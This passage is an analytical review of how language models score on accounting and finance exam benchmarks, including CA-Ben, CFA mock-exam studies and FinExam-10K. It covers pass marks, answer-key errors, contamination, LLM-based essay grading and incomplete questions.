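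The result suggests that much of what GPT-4 lacked was knowledge of the Japanese rules, not the ability to apply them. *ファイナンシャル・プランニングの自動化に向けたGPT-4及びRAGの性能評価*, by Nishiwaki, Onuma and colleagues at the Japan Research Institute, supports this for financial planning. They gave GPT-4 retrieved financial knowledge on questions from the planners' exam and found that it could use the material in its answers. A score without retrieval therefore underrates how much such a model can help an accountant who supplies the standards, but it does show how much the model is likely to get wrong without them. "Passing" on auditing alone is only a point of comparison, since candidates pass or fail the first stage on their total across the four subjects.

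### Later scores

Hirano kept adding models to the project's public leaderboard after the paper, up to about May 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o raised the best audit score to 53.0 percent, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored highest on financial planning, with 55.6 percent. No model on the leaderboard got more than 31 of the 38 cma_basics questions right, and GPT-4-32k still had the highest average.

GPT-4o scored 15 points above GPT-4 on auditing but 11 points below it on financial planning. The financial planning gap is 52 questions, too many for sampling error to explain. GPT-4o may have been less accurate on Japanese tax and pensions, though that would be odd for a newer model from the same developer. The scoring rule may also have caused the gap. The options in the financial planning task, fp2, are numbered, so if GPT-4o sometimes went through them in order before choosing, the program would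 have recorded 1 as its answer. Counting how often the program recorded 1 for each model would test this.

Newer models have passed the audit paper without help. In *Performance Evaluation of Generative AI in Accounting and Auditing*, Hirose tested versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on published past papers in the subject. The latest models scored above both the passing threshold and the candidates' average, in an exam with a pass rate of about 10 percent. Because the papers were public, some of the questions may have been in the models' training data. This is much less likely for the May 2026 CPA papers in JFinBench, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 97.1 percent across all four subjects without tools.

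## CA-Ben and the US accounting exams

*Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* (Gupta, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) introduced CA-Ben, a multiple-choice benchmark whose 14 papers use questions from the exams of the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI). The benchmark can cover only part of the chartered accountancy exam because candidates earn most of their marks by writing answers.

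### Which parts of the exam CA-Ben covers

ICAI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Current Scheme of Education and Training* (2026) describes three levels. Foundation, the entry level, has four papers, and Intermediate and Final have six each. Candidates do two years of practical training between Intermediate and Final. The Foundation papers in accounting and business law require written answers, and the other two are multiple-choice. In every Intermediate and Final paper, multiple-choice questions about short cases carry 30 percent of the marks and written answers carry the rest.

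CA-Ben contains the two multiple-choice Foundation papers and the multiple-choice questions from the twelve higher papers. If it includes all of these questions, it covers 560 of the qualification's 1,600 marks, or 35 percent. It leaves out the Foundation accounting paper, presumably because that paper requires written answers.

Gupta and colleagues don't report the number of items, name the exam sittings or explain where the answer key came from. The scores are consistent with 388 items in all, 100 in each Foundation paper, 14 to 16 in each of eleven higher papers and 24 in the remaining one. One Foundation paper includes "Business and Commercial Knowledge", which is not among the papers in the syllabus that ICAI introduced in July 2023, so this paper probably comes from the previous syllabus. The Intermediate and Final papers use the new syllabus's names.

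Each exam paper is a markdown text file, which can preserve a table as rows of text. Gupta and colleagues describe no special treatment for tables or legal questions, and they used the same standard prompt for every question. A short script then searched each reply for a letter from A to D after the word "Answer" or "Result".

The CA-Ben researchers set the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words, at 0.75. They write that models more often failed to choose an option at lower settings. At this fairly high temperature, a second run would give somewhat different scores, but they report only one score per exam paper. They also divide the number of correct answers by the number of questions a model attempted. This may explain why Mistral Large scored 41.7 percent in advanced accounting, which fits 5 right out of 12, while the other models' scores fit a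 paper of 15 questions. If the script found no answer to the other three questions, counting them as wrong would lower the score to 33.3 percent.

### Strong on auditing, near chance on tax

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The item counts are inferred from the scores.

| Paper | Items | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
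| **Foundation** | | | | | | | |
| Mathematics, logic, statistics | 100 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 41.0 | 56.0 |
| Business economics | 100 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 62.0 |
| **Intermediate** | | | | | | | |
| Advanced accounting | 15 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 41.7 | 46.7 |
| Corporate law | 15 | 73.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
| Taxation | 15 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 31.3 | 33.3 |
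| Cost accounting | 15 | 20.0 | 46.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Auditing and ethics | 15 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| Financial and strategic management | 16 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 68.8 |
| **Final** | | | | | | | |
| Financial reporting | 14 | 71.4 | 78.6 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 42.9 | 64.3 |
| Advanced financial management | 15 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 41.7 | 53.3 |
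| Advanced auditing | 14 | 78.6 | 64.3 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Direct tax | 15 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 13.3 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| Indirect tax | 15 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Integrated business solutions | 24 | 41.7 | 62.5 | 20.8 | 41.7 | 29.2 | 41.7 |

Claude has the highest average, but its lead over GPT-4o comes from the Foundation level. On the 188 Intermediate and Final questions, Claude got 103 right and GPT-4o got 101. Single exam papers are too short to rank the models. For example, a score of 40 percent on 15 questions has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 65 percent.

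Together, the six models answered about 74 percent of questions correctly on the two auditing papers, 33 percent on cost accounting and 29 percent on the three tax papers. Guessing among four options would earn 25 percent. Gupta and colleagues blame errors in multi-step calculations and misread legal terms, but they don't count either. Legal content alone doesn't seem to explain the low tax scores, since the models did much better on corporate law. A tax question usually requires both a precise rule and a calculation, and a model that gets either wrong misses the answer.

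The paper's title promises too much. ICAI requires at least 40 percent in each paper and 50 percent overall, and none of the six models reached 40 percent in every paper at Intermediate or at Final. At Foundation they would also have lost marks for wrong answers. ICAI deducts a quarter of a mark for each one, so a candidate who answers all 100 questions and gets *c* right earns

$$c - \frac{100 - c}{4}$$

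marks. Claude's 60 right answers become 50 marks on each paper, exactly the overall pass mark, and no other model reaches it. GPT-4o's 50 right answers in mathematics become 37.5 marks, which is a fail.

### The 2026 retest

Four of the same researchers later tested whether a small model could do better with reference material. In *AI-Enabled Question-Answering for Chartered Accountancy*, Gupta, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, compressed to run on two old graphics cards. They split ICAI's study material and other texts into 1,000-character passages, then retrieved the closest passage for each question and added it to the question.

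| Level | Model alone (%) | With retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 58.7 | 80.4 |
| Intermediate | 34.9 | 48.1 |
| Final | 33.0 | 48.6 |

The largest gain, 30 points, was on the Foundation mathematics paper, although looking up a rule should help least there. Scores didn't improve on corporate law, where it should help a lot. The passages may have contained worked examples of similar problems, which would be a fair way to help. They may also have contained some of the benchmark's questions with their answers, since ICAI produced both the exams and the study material. The researchers report no check for this overlap, though one would be easy to run.

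They also report that the small system matches GPT-4o and Claude, at 22 of 32 points, on a measure that counts passed papers and gives more weight to higher levels. But by their own scores, GPT-4o and Claude each passed five Final papers at the 40 percent pass mark, not the four they counted, so both should have 25 points. The small system ties with Mistral Large and Phi 4 instead, and three of its ten passes are at exactly 40 percent.

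The system still failed tax, scoring 33.3 percent on the Intermediate paper and 26.7 percent on indirect tax. A tax problem often requires a rate, a threshold and an exemption from different pages, but the system retrieved only one passage per question.

### ChatGPT on the American exams

Research on the US exams began earlier, and its results are now dated. In January 2023, Bommarito, Bommarito and colleagues tested one of ChatGPT's predecessors on a sample of the CPA exam's tax and regulation section (*GPT as Knowledge Worker*). For *The ChatGPT Artificial Intelligence Chatbot* (Wood, Lawson and Street), 329 authors at 186 institutions pooled 28,085 questions from their own accounting courses and from textbook question banks. ChatGPT got 56.5 percent fully right, and students did significantly better. In April 2023, journalists ran ChatGPT through a training company's practice CPA exam,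 and it failed all four sections (*We had ChatGPT take the CPA exam — and it failed*, Financial Planning).

Eulerich, Sanatizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is it All Hype?*, then tested newer versions on four qualifications: the CPA, the certified management accountant (CMA), the certified internal auditor (CIA) and the enrolled agent, who represents taxpayers before the US tax authority. The exams are secret, so the team used practice questions. The CPA and CMA questions came from Becker, a commercial training company, and the CIA questions came from the internal auditors' training system, in German translation. The enrolled agent questions came from preparation websites and the tax authority's site. The team drew 150 to 300 questions for each exam section and kept only multiple-choice questions without images.

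| Setting | Average score (%) | Exams passed in full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53.1 | none |
| GPT-4 | 69.6 | CIA |
| GPT-4 with ten worked examples | 76.2 | CIA, CMA |
| GPT-4 with examples, written reasoning and tools | 85.1 | all four |

Scores differ widely between subjects. GPT-3.5's lowest score was 37.3 percent, on the enrolled agent section about individuals' taxes. According to Strategic Finance, a magazine for management accountants, GPT-4 given no examples averaged less than 70 percent on the CPA exam but got 82 percent on its auditing section. The later results for India show the same gap between auditing and tax.

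In the last setting, the model wrote out its reasoning and could use a calculator and a web search. Search could inflate scores on practice questions by finding the answers. But the gain was much larger on questions that require applying knowledge than on those that test recall, so the calculator and the reasoning probably account for most of it. Eulerich and colleagues also found that the search tool didn't always return anything useful.

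On copyright, they note that OpenAI doesn't train on text sent through its programming interface, so the test didn't leak protected questions to the company. This doesn't settle whether the training companies had licensed the questions for research. The team didn't publish the questions, though it offers its data on request. This limits contamination but makes the answer key hard for outsiders to check.

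Newer models need less help. A 2024 comparison reported in Financial Planning's *Which generative AI model did best on the CPA exam?* ranked GPT-4 first among five models on CPA preparation questions, with tax and regulation again its weakest section. Bloomberg Government's *CFA, CPA Exams Prove Valuable Skills—Regardless of AI's Progress* reported that models were comfortably passing simulated CPA exams by October 2025. These tests used different questions, so they don't show how much any model improved on the 2023 set.

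### Answers that expire

Accounting exams go out of date faster than most because legislators change tax law nearly every year. Here is a made-up question in the style of the Indian taxation papers. A resident individual has a total income of 1,000,000 rupees, all taxed at the ordinary rates of India's default tax regime. How much income tax is due, including the 4 percent surcharge called cess?

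| Income earned in | Calculation | Tax due (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 300,000 at 5%, 300,000 at 10%, 100,000 at 15%, plus cess | 62,400 |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 400,000 at 5%, 300,000 at 10%, plus cess | 52,000 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 400,000 at 5%, 200,000 at 10%, then a rebate that cancels the tax | 0 |

Each figure was correct for one year and would be a plausible answer option. If the question doesn't give the year, a model using the latest rates would answer zero and be marked wrong against an answer key from 2024.

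Exam bodies avoid this confusion by announcing which law each sitting tests, which can differ from the law in force. India replaced its Income-tax Act of 1961 with a new one from 1 April 2026, but ICAI's *Applicability of the Income-tax Act, 2025 from May 2027 CA Exams Onwards* (2025) delays testing the new act until the May 2027 exams. For the May 2026 sitting, ICAI specified the old act as amended in 2025, and company law as it stood on 31 October 2025. For India's company secretary exams, ICSI's *Applicability of the Finance Act, 2025 for December, 2026 Examinations* (2026) similarly ties the December 2026 tax papers to income earned before April 2026.

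Copying the questions without these notices leaves out the date of the law being tested. This may partly explain the low tax scores on CA-Ben, since Gupta and colleagues mention no date for the law, and the models may have applied another year's rates. Repeating the tax papers with the year and the relevant rates in the prompt would test this. Outdated answers would distort the results considerably, because every paper counts equally in the level scores and two of the six Final papers are on tax.

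An old question stays valid if the prompt states the date of the law, as Sugiura and colleagues do in JFinBench, but it then tests knowledge of old law. Updating the answer key takes more work. ICAI's *Income-tax Act, 2025 and Income-tax Rules, 2026 (and Forms)* (2026) announces tables that match the new act's sections to the old ones, which would help with questions that ask for a section number, but someone would have to recalculate the answer to every question that depends on a rate or threshold. Retrieval doesn't remove the problem, because study material for a later sitting can lead a model away from the answer in an older key.

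The exams also change. In January 2024, the CPA exam dropped its business environment section, one of the four that Eulerich and colleagues tested, so nobody can compare their scores on that section with results from the current exam.

### What multiple choice leaves out

In the written parts of an accounting exam, candidates prepare accounts, calculate tax or advise a client. An examiner can give marks for a sound method even if the final figure is wrong. Benchmark makers mostly leave these parts out because marking them is expensive. Japan's first-stage audit questions are already multiple-choice. JFinBench is unusual in keeping tax essays.

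A written calculation can also become a multiple-choice question, with the final figure as the right option and the results of common mistakes as the wrong ones. But the options give the model help that the written question doesn't. An answer that matches none of them must be wrong, so the model can try again, and it can sometimes rule out options without doing the calculation.

Tests of accounting work suggest that the tasks multiple-choice exams leave out matter. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports a software company's 2026 test in which most models answered questions about accounting standards very well but did much worse at creating structured records. GPT-5.4 came first with 77.3 percent. On the later leaderboard, DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), two versions of Gemini 4 share first place with 91.1 percent. The exact ranking deserves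 little weight because the scores are consistent with a test of only 101 questions and DualEntry sells accounting software. But the rise in the top score, about 14 points within a year, is large enough to suggest that models are also improving quickly at these tasks.

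## CFA mock exams and FinExam-10K

Since 2023, at least five research teams have given language models mock CFA exams. Some also marked written answers, which the makers of accounting benchmarks mostly avoided.

### The three levels

Level I has 180 separate questions with three options each, on ten topics from ethics to derivatives. Level II has 88 questions in 22 sets of four. Each set comes with a case about a company or a client, usually several paragraphs and a table or two, and candidates must find the relevant figures before applying a formula. Level III is mainly about managing portfolios. Half of its marks come from multiple-choice questions on cases and half from written answers.

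*Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* (Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues, 2023) reprints a typical Level II question, which asks for a property company's adjusted funds from operations per share, a measure of the cash it earns. The answer choices are $6.80, $7.16 and $8.43, and the case contains the figures needed for the calculation. In one collection of official mock exams, the average question, including any case text, has 146 characters at Level I, 2,148 at Level II and 2,538 at Level III (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*).

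The CFA Institute doesn't publish its actual exams, so researchers use mock exams. Some buy them from AnalystPrep, a training company, and others use the institute's own practice exams. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) notes that no official Level III questions from after 2018 are public.

### Estimating the pass mark

The institute also keeps the required percentage secret. Its experts use the Angoff method. For example, if they estimate that a just-competent candidate has a 90, 60 and 45 percent chance of answering three questions correctly, the candidate's expected score is 1.95 out of 3, so the pass mark would be 65 percent.

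Callanan and colleagues relied on pass mark estimates that candidates had posted on Reddit. The estimated average for Level I was 65 percent in December 2019 and 71.1 percent in February 2021. The estimates for June 2019 were 62.8 percent for Level II and 57.4 percent for Level III. For Level I, the team required 70 percent overall and 60 percent in every topic, a rule that Patel and colleagues later adopted. For Level II, it required 60 percent overall and 50 percent in every topic.

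The overall thresholds are reasonable guesses, but the topic minimums have little support. The same reports from candidates suggest that people can pass Level I with less than 50 percent in three or even four topics. A model could therefore fail under the researchers' rule with scores that would be enough for a person to pass.

Later teams made their own estimates of the Level III passing score. Patel and colleagues require an average of 63 percent across the multiple-choice and written halves. Yao and colleagues, who tested only the multiple-choice half, require 60 percent overall and 50 percent in every topic. Shetty and colleagues give 63 percent in one part of their paper and 65 percent in another. Patel and colleagues recorded GPT-4's 62.0 percent average on Level III as a fail, but it would have passed at 60 percent.

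### From GPT-4 to the reasoning models

Callanan and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on five mock exams for Level I and two for Level II. GPT-4 passed Level I, scoring 73 to 75 percent depending on the prompt. ChatGPT scored at most 63 percent on Level I and 48 percent on Level II.

GPT-4's result on Level II depended on the prompt, though later papers often record it as a fail. With a plain prompt it scored 57.4 percent, which Callanan and colleagues call unclear. By their own rule this was a fail, because GPT-4 also scored below 50 percent in ethics, economics and portfolio management. It passed with step-by-step prompting, at 61.4 percent, and with four worked examples, at 60.5 percent. The two mock exams have only 176 questions in total, too few to tell whether GPT-4's true score was above 60 percent. The 95 percent interval around 61.4 runs from about 54 to 69 percent.

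Step-by-step prompting helped less than the team expected on Level I. Among the questions that GPT-4 got right with a plain prompt but wrong with step-by-step prompting, the team found that half of the errors came from missing or mistaken knowledge. A model that writes out a false premise tends to build on it, so it can do worse than guessing among the three options, which is right a third of the time.

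*The State of the Art of Large Language Models* (Mahfouz, Callanan and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on AnalystPrep's mock exams for all three CFA levels. The best models passed the first two. GPT-4o scored 88.1 percent on Level I and 76.7 on Level II, but only 55.0 percent on Level III, where it earned 46.2 percent of the marks for written answers. Claude 3 Opus had the best multiple-choice score on Level III, 65.8 percent, but earned just 6.8 percent of the written marks. Financial knowledge alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large between the two formats. The team observed that in weaker essays, models often recited too much and explained too little, and that some models gave no answer at all.

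By mid-2025 several models had passed Level III. Shetty and colleagues gave 23 models 60 multiple-choice questions and 43 essay questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79.1 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.9 percent. The top models' multiple-choice scores were within a few points of one another, too close to rank them on only 60 questions, but their essay scores differed much more.

Patel and colleagues then covered all three levels in December 2025 with 980 questions:

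- 540 from three Level I papers, in the institute's 2024 practice material
- 176 from two Level II papers, in its 2025 practice material
- 264 from three Level III papers by AnalystPrep, half multiple-choice and half written

The table gives the percentage scores with step-by-step prompting. The last column is the average that decides Level III.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III multiple-choice | Level III written | Level III average |
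|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0 | 92.0 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| Grok 4 | 95.9 | 86.4 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 72.0 | 76.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 75.0 | 71.8 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 73.9 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 58.1 | 62.0 |
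| ChatGPT | 64.4 | 48.3 | 52.3 | 44.4 | 48.4 |

All six reasoning models and GPT-4o passed every level. The highest scores came from plain prompts, with Gemini 3.0 Pro at 97.6 percent on Level I and GPT-5 at 94.3 percent on Level II. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 97.6 percent as a Level II score. GPT-5 beat Gemini 3.0 Pro on Level II by two questions out of 176.

The newer Level I papers seem about as hard as those of 2023 for a model that answers directly, although they have far fewer calculations. With a plain prompt, ChatGPT scored 58.8 percent on the 2023 papers and 58.9 on the newer ones, and GPT-4 scored 73.2 and 73.3. On Level II, both models scored two or three points lower on the newer papers. Most of the rise in scores from GPT-4 to Gemini 3.0 Pro must therefore come from the models or from contamination.

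### Who marks the essays?

Patel and colleagues used o4-mini to grade the written half of Level III. The model received the case, the question, a reference answer, AnalystPrep's marking guide and the response, and returned a whole number of marks. No person checked the marks. The team warns that grader models tend to favour long answers and may miss subtle errors of logic.

These marks were much higher than earlier ones. GPT-4o's written score was 66.7 percent, compared with 46.2 percent in the tests by Mahfouz and colleagues. Patel and colleagues attribute the rise to newer papers and a newer version of the model. But ChatGPT's written score also rose, from 17.4 to 44.4 percent, while its multiple-choice score rose by only 8 points. An old model is unlikely to have improved so much at essays alone, so the new essay questions were probably easier or the marking more generous. Mahfouz and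 colleagues had GPT-4o draft the marks and a CFA charterholder verify them.

Human marking isn't always stricter. Shetty and colleagues had a certified expert mark all 989 written answers from their models, and the expert gave 5.6 points more on average than GPT-4.1 did. The two gave the same mark on about 70 percent of the questions. With only one human marker, we can't tell whether the expert was lenient or GPT-4.1 was harsh.

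Even with this uncertainty, most of the models that passed Level III would still pass. If every written score in the table were 27 points lower, the full size of ChatGPT's jump, the averages would fall by 13.5 points. Gemini 3.0 Pro would still have about 73 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 would be just above 63 percent. Among the reasoning models, only GPT-5 would fail. The result would be more reliable if several charterholders marked the same answers independently, without knowing which model wrote them.

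### Disputed answers and contamination

When a model scores 97 percent, a few doubtful entries in the answer key can account for much of the remaining 3 percent. Patel and colleagues reproduce one Level I question that they count as a GPT-5 error. It concerns Modigliani and Miller's theorem that, without taxes, a company's value doesn't depend on how much it borrows. For example, if investors require a 10 percent return on the company as a whole, lenders require 5 percent, and debt supplies half of the money, shareholders must require 15 percent, because 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 10. The keyed answer is that shareholders demand a higher return as debt grows. GPT-5 chose the statement that the rising cost of equity exactly offsets the cheaper debt. Both statements follow from the example, so GPT-5's answer is defensible.

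The six reasoning models' Level III errors are concentrated in performance measurement. The models answered 43 percent of the questions on that topic correctly (31 of 72 attempts), compared with 83 percent of the other multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 did better on the topic than all six. The topic has only 12 questions, so one misleading case or wrong answer key could produce this pattern.

Patel and colleagues argue that contamination is unlikely because their practice papers were recent and behind a paywall, but concede that paraphrased questions may have reached training text. They report no test for this. AnalystPrep alone has served more than 100,000 candidates, any of whom could have posted a question. The version of GPT-4 they tested dates from June 2023, before the practice papers appeared, so it can't have seen them. This doesn't rule out contamination in models from 2025.

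### Giving models the curriculum

CFA candidates study from an official curriculum, and Yao and colleagues tested whether models do better when they can consult it. They used 1,560 multiple-choice questions from the CFA Institute's own mock exams. For each question, the model first wrote a summary of at most 50 words and five to ten keywords. A search program compared these with curriculum passages for the question's exam level and topic and returned the five closest. The model then received these passages and answered the question.

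| Level | Questions | GPT-4o alone | with curriculum | o3-mini alone | with curriculum | o1 alone | with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 900 | 78.6 | 79.4 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| II | 440 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 79.8 | 84.3 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| III | 220 | 64.1 | 68.6 | 70.9 | 76.4 | 79.1 | 87.7 |

The curriculum produced worthwhile gains on Level III. For o1 it added 19 correct answers out of 220, which is probably too many to be due to chance. On Level I it added almost nothing, even for GPT-4o, which still had plenty of room to improve.

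The answer format may explain part of GPT-4o's result. The prompt required the letter before the explanation, so GPT-4o had to choose before it could reason. On Level I, 55 of its 185 errors with the curriculum had the right explanation but the wrong letter. The models o1 and o3-mini, which reason before they reply, each made three such errors.

Mahfouz and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they gave textbook passages to Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model. Its Level I score rose from 68.3 percent to as much as 80.0 percent, but gains on the higher levels were small and irregular. Llama probably lacked basic facts that the textbook supplied. Some passages may also have explained nearly the same problems, because AnalystPrep produced both the textbooks and the mock exams. Even when the team supplied the passage that AnalystPrep had paired with each question, Llama got only 77.6 percent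 on Level I.

### How FinExam-10K was built

The mock-exam studies that give a total used between 980 and 1,560 questions. The studies mostly couldn't publish their questions. *FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger English collection, released in August 2026. It has 10,198 multiple-choice questions for the CFA and for the FRM, the risk managers' certificate. The team took them from preparation materials and excluded official exam content. Three quarters of the questions are for the CFA, and almost half of the total are for CFA Level I.

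The team started with 15,199 questions and kept the 13,715 that came with a usable explanation. This removed about a third of the FRM questions but hardly any CFA ones. Removing duplicates left 10,345 questions, and the team set aside 147 of these because they were written questions.

Four people then rechecked every question, along with its options, answer and explanation. Three outside reviewers each took the levels closest to their training, and the lead curator then went through all 10,198 questions. They accepted 95.4 percent without substantive change, revised the wording or options of 221 questions and corrected 36 answers. Most collections of this size are checked less carefully. But the reviewer for CFA Level III had passed only Level II, and the reviewer for the second FRM part had passed only the first. They can catch a wrong formula more easily than a doubtful judgement about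 a client's portfolio.

Lin and colleagues released the 5,110 questions that their sources labelled as mock or practice exams and held out the other 5,088. Holding out whole questions protects them better than withholding only the answers, as FinEval and CFinBench do. However, the held-out questions had already appeared in study material. Ten of the 17 models tested also run on their providers' servers, so testing them meant sending those companies the held-out questions.

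Among questions with nothing missing, all 17 models scored higher on the released set than on the held-out set, by 2.2 points on average. Such a gap can reveal memorization only if the two sets are alike, but Level I questions make up 61 percent of the released set and 33 percent of the held-out set. The released set's easier mix could explain the gap without any memorization. A random split within each level would have made the comparison more informative.

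The team plans a new version every quarter, with checkpoints in February, May, August and November. Regular versions help if they replace leaked questions and correct faulty ones. The paper doesn't state whether the team will add new questions or mainly repair the existing ones.

### The difficulty formula

Lin and colleagues measured difficulty by how many of the 17 models answered a question correctly. Ten of these were hosted models, which the team reached through a provider, and seven were local models, which it ran on its own hardware. So that the larger group wouldn't dominate, the formula takes the share of correct answers in each group and averages the two. If *h<sub>i</sub>* hosted models and *l<sub>i</sub>* local models answer question *i* correctly, its score is

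$$s_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{h_i}{10} + \frac{l_i}{7}\right)$$

A question is Easy if its score is at least 2/3, Hard if it is at most 1/3, and Medium otherwise. If six of the ten hosted models and none of the seven local ones get a question right, its score is ½ × 0.6 = 0.30, so it is Hard. Under a plain average it would be Medium, because 6 of 17 models is 35 percent. The weighting gives each local model more influence than each hosted one, and the local models are mostly weaker, so 1,437 questions are Hard, compared with 1,347 under a plain average.

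When the team reports a model's score on the Hard questions, it recalculates the bands from the other 16 models. Otherwise the model's own mistakes would push questions into the Hard band.

### Hard questions that were only incomplete

Many questions in FinExam-10K lost the case needed to answer them when the source files were converted to single records, because those files often kept several questions under one shared text or table. A question about a property company's funds from operations, for example, would then offer three dollar amounts and no data to calculate from. The re-annotators restored the missing material when they could find it in the source and otherwise kept the question without it.

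| Band | Questions | With everything needed to answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6,578 | 5,929 | 90% |
| Medium | 2,183 | 1,324 | 61% |
| Hard | 1,437 | 372 | 26% |
| All | 10,198 | 7,625 | 75% |

Only 372 of the 1,437 Hard questions are complete. All 17 models missed the same 188 questions, and only 47 of those are complete. The difficulty formula counts model failures, and models fail on questions with no data much as they fail on questions that need expert judgement. The main lesson of FinExam-10K is that a question every model misses may be broken rather than hard. Anyone who uses model failures to find difficult questions needs to check for this first.

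After fixing the difficulty bands, Lin and colleagues found that some questions were incomplete. They checked 30 questions from each band by hand and found 1 incomplete question in the Easy band, 5 in the Medium and 17 in the Hard. An automatic labeller matched their labels on 88 of the 90 questions, and they used it for the whole collection. The curator then rechecked every Hard question by hand, so the Hard figures are the most reliable. The 636 questions that lack a table, figure or exhibit and the 341 that lack a shared case account for fewer than half of the 2,573 incomplete questions.

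A length check before testing would have caught many of the missing cases, since the average Level II question in the official mock exams is over 2,000 characters long with its case. Storing a case identifier with each question would have prevented most of the loss, and Lin and colleagues plan to do this in future versions.

### What the scores look like with and without the gaps

The table gives percentages for a selection of the 17 models.

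| Model | All questions | Complete questions | Hard | Complete Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.29 | 95.96 | 34.68 | 54.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.75 | 95.32 | 30.14 | 39.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.40 | 93.01 | 26.63 | 26.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.82 | 90.24 | 23.02 | 21.24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.76 | 85.88 | 16.09 | 5.65 |
| GPT-4o | 69.15 | 78.26 | 15.42 | 12.90 |
| ODA-Fin-RL-8B (finance-tuned) | 68.07 | 77.64 | 14.09 | 6.99 |

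The best overall score on FinExam-10K is 85.29 percent, but the best score on complete questions is close to 96 percent, about what reasoning models get on the CFA mock exams. The exact ranks call for some caution because the models ran with different settings. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro used a low reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a high one.

CFA Level II looked hardest largely because so many of its questions were missing their cases. On the full collection, every model scored lower on Level II than on Level III, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the order of the levels doesn't determine difficulty. On complete questions alone, 14 of the 17 models scored higher on Level II, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's Level II score rose from 71.7 to 93.9 percent.

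Gemini 3.1 Pro also answered about 54 percent of the incomplete questions correctly, a figure obtained by subtracting the complete questions from the total. Random guessing would yield at most 33 percent. Some of these questions probably need less of the case than the labeller assumed, and a model can often rule out an implausible option. Gemini may also have memorized some of them from the study material. Comparing its accuracy on these questions with its accuracy on newly written incomplete ones would help to separate memory from informed guessing.

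Weak models scored below the 30.4 percent expected from guessing on the complete Hard questions. On the typical complete Hard question, 92 percent of the wrong answers were the same option. This pattern could come from a tempting wrong option, which a well-designed exam question has, or from a wrong answer key. On 41 of the 188 questions that all models missed, every model chose the same option. The reviewers corrected 36 keys before they had any model answers, so those 41 questions are an obvious place to look for more wrong keys.

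### A formula library instead of a curriculum

Lin and colleagues also tested retrieval from a library of small programs for financial formulas, rather than from study texts. In the first method, a search program found candidate formulas for each question and a language model judged which were relevant. The second method also followed links between related formulas. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.75 percent without retrieval, 79.43 percent with the first method and 79.84 percent with the second. GPT-4o, which wrote a program to solve each question, scored 69.37 percent without retrieval and about 68 percent with either method.

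These small net changes combine many corrections with many new errors. With the first method, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 505 wrong answers but changed 538 right ones to wrong. The judge had found no relevant formula for 69 percent of the questions, which is unsurprising because many ask for a definition or a judgement. For GPT-4o, the linked search scored almost three points higher than the plain one on questions with exactly one relevant formula. On questions with none, it still supplied three formulas and scored about a point lower.

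The team then trained a small classifier on the released questions to predict when retrieval would help. It selected 404 of the 5,088 held-out questions for retrieval, which raised the score from 70.83 to 71.23 percent, a net gain of 20 correct answers. The gain is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and too small to matter much in practice. The curriculum was a better source for retrieval, at least on Level III, because it contains the rules and conventions those questions test.

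### RealFin: removing a premise on purpose

Advisers often get questions that lack necessary information, and they should ask for it. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle this by deleting necessary information from exam-style questions. Three of its four authors also worked on FinExam-10K, where similar gaps arose by accident.

They started with 604 English questions from CFA preparation material and 574 Chinese ones from CPA teaching material. Two annotators then removed conditions from many of these to make 842 revised questions that still read naturally but have no single justified answer. They removed four kinds of condition:

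- background assumptions, such as the path of interest rates
- the method that links the data to the answer, such as a valuation model or a way of calculating depreciation
- limits in a contract, such as a promise to lenders
- the standard that applies, such as international or American accounting rules

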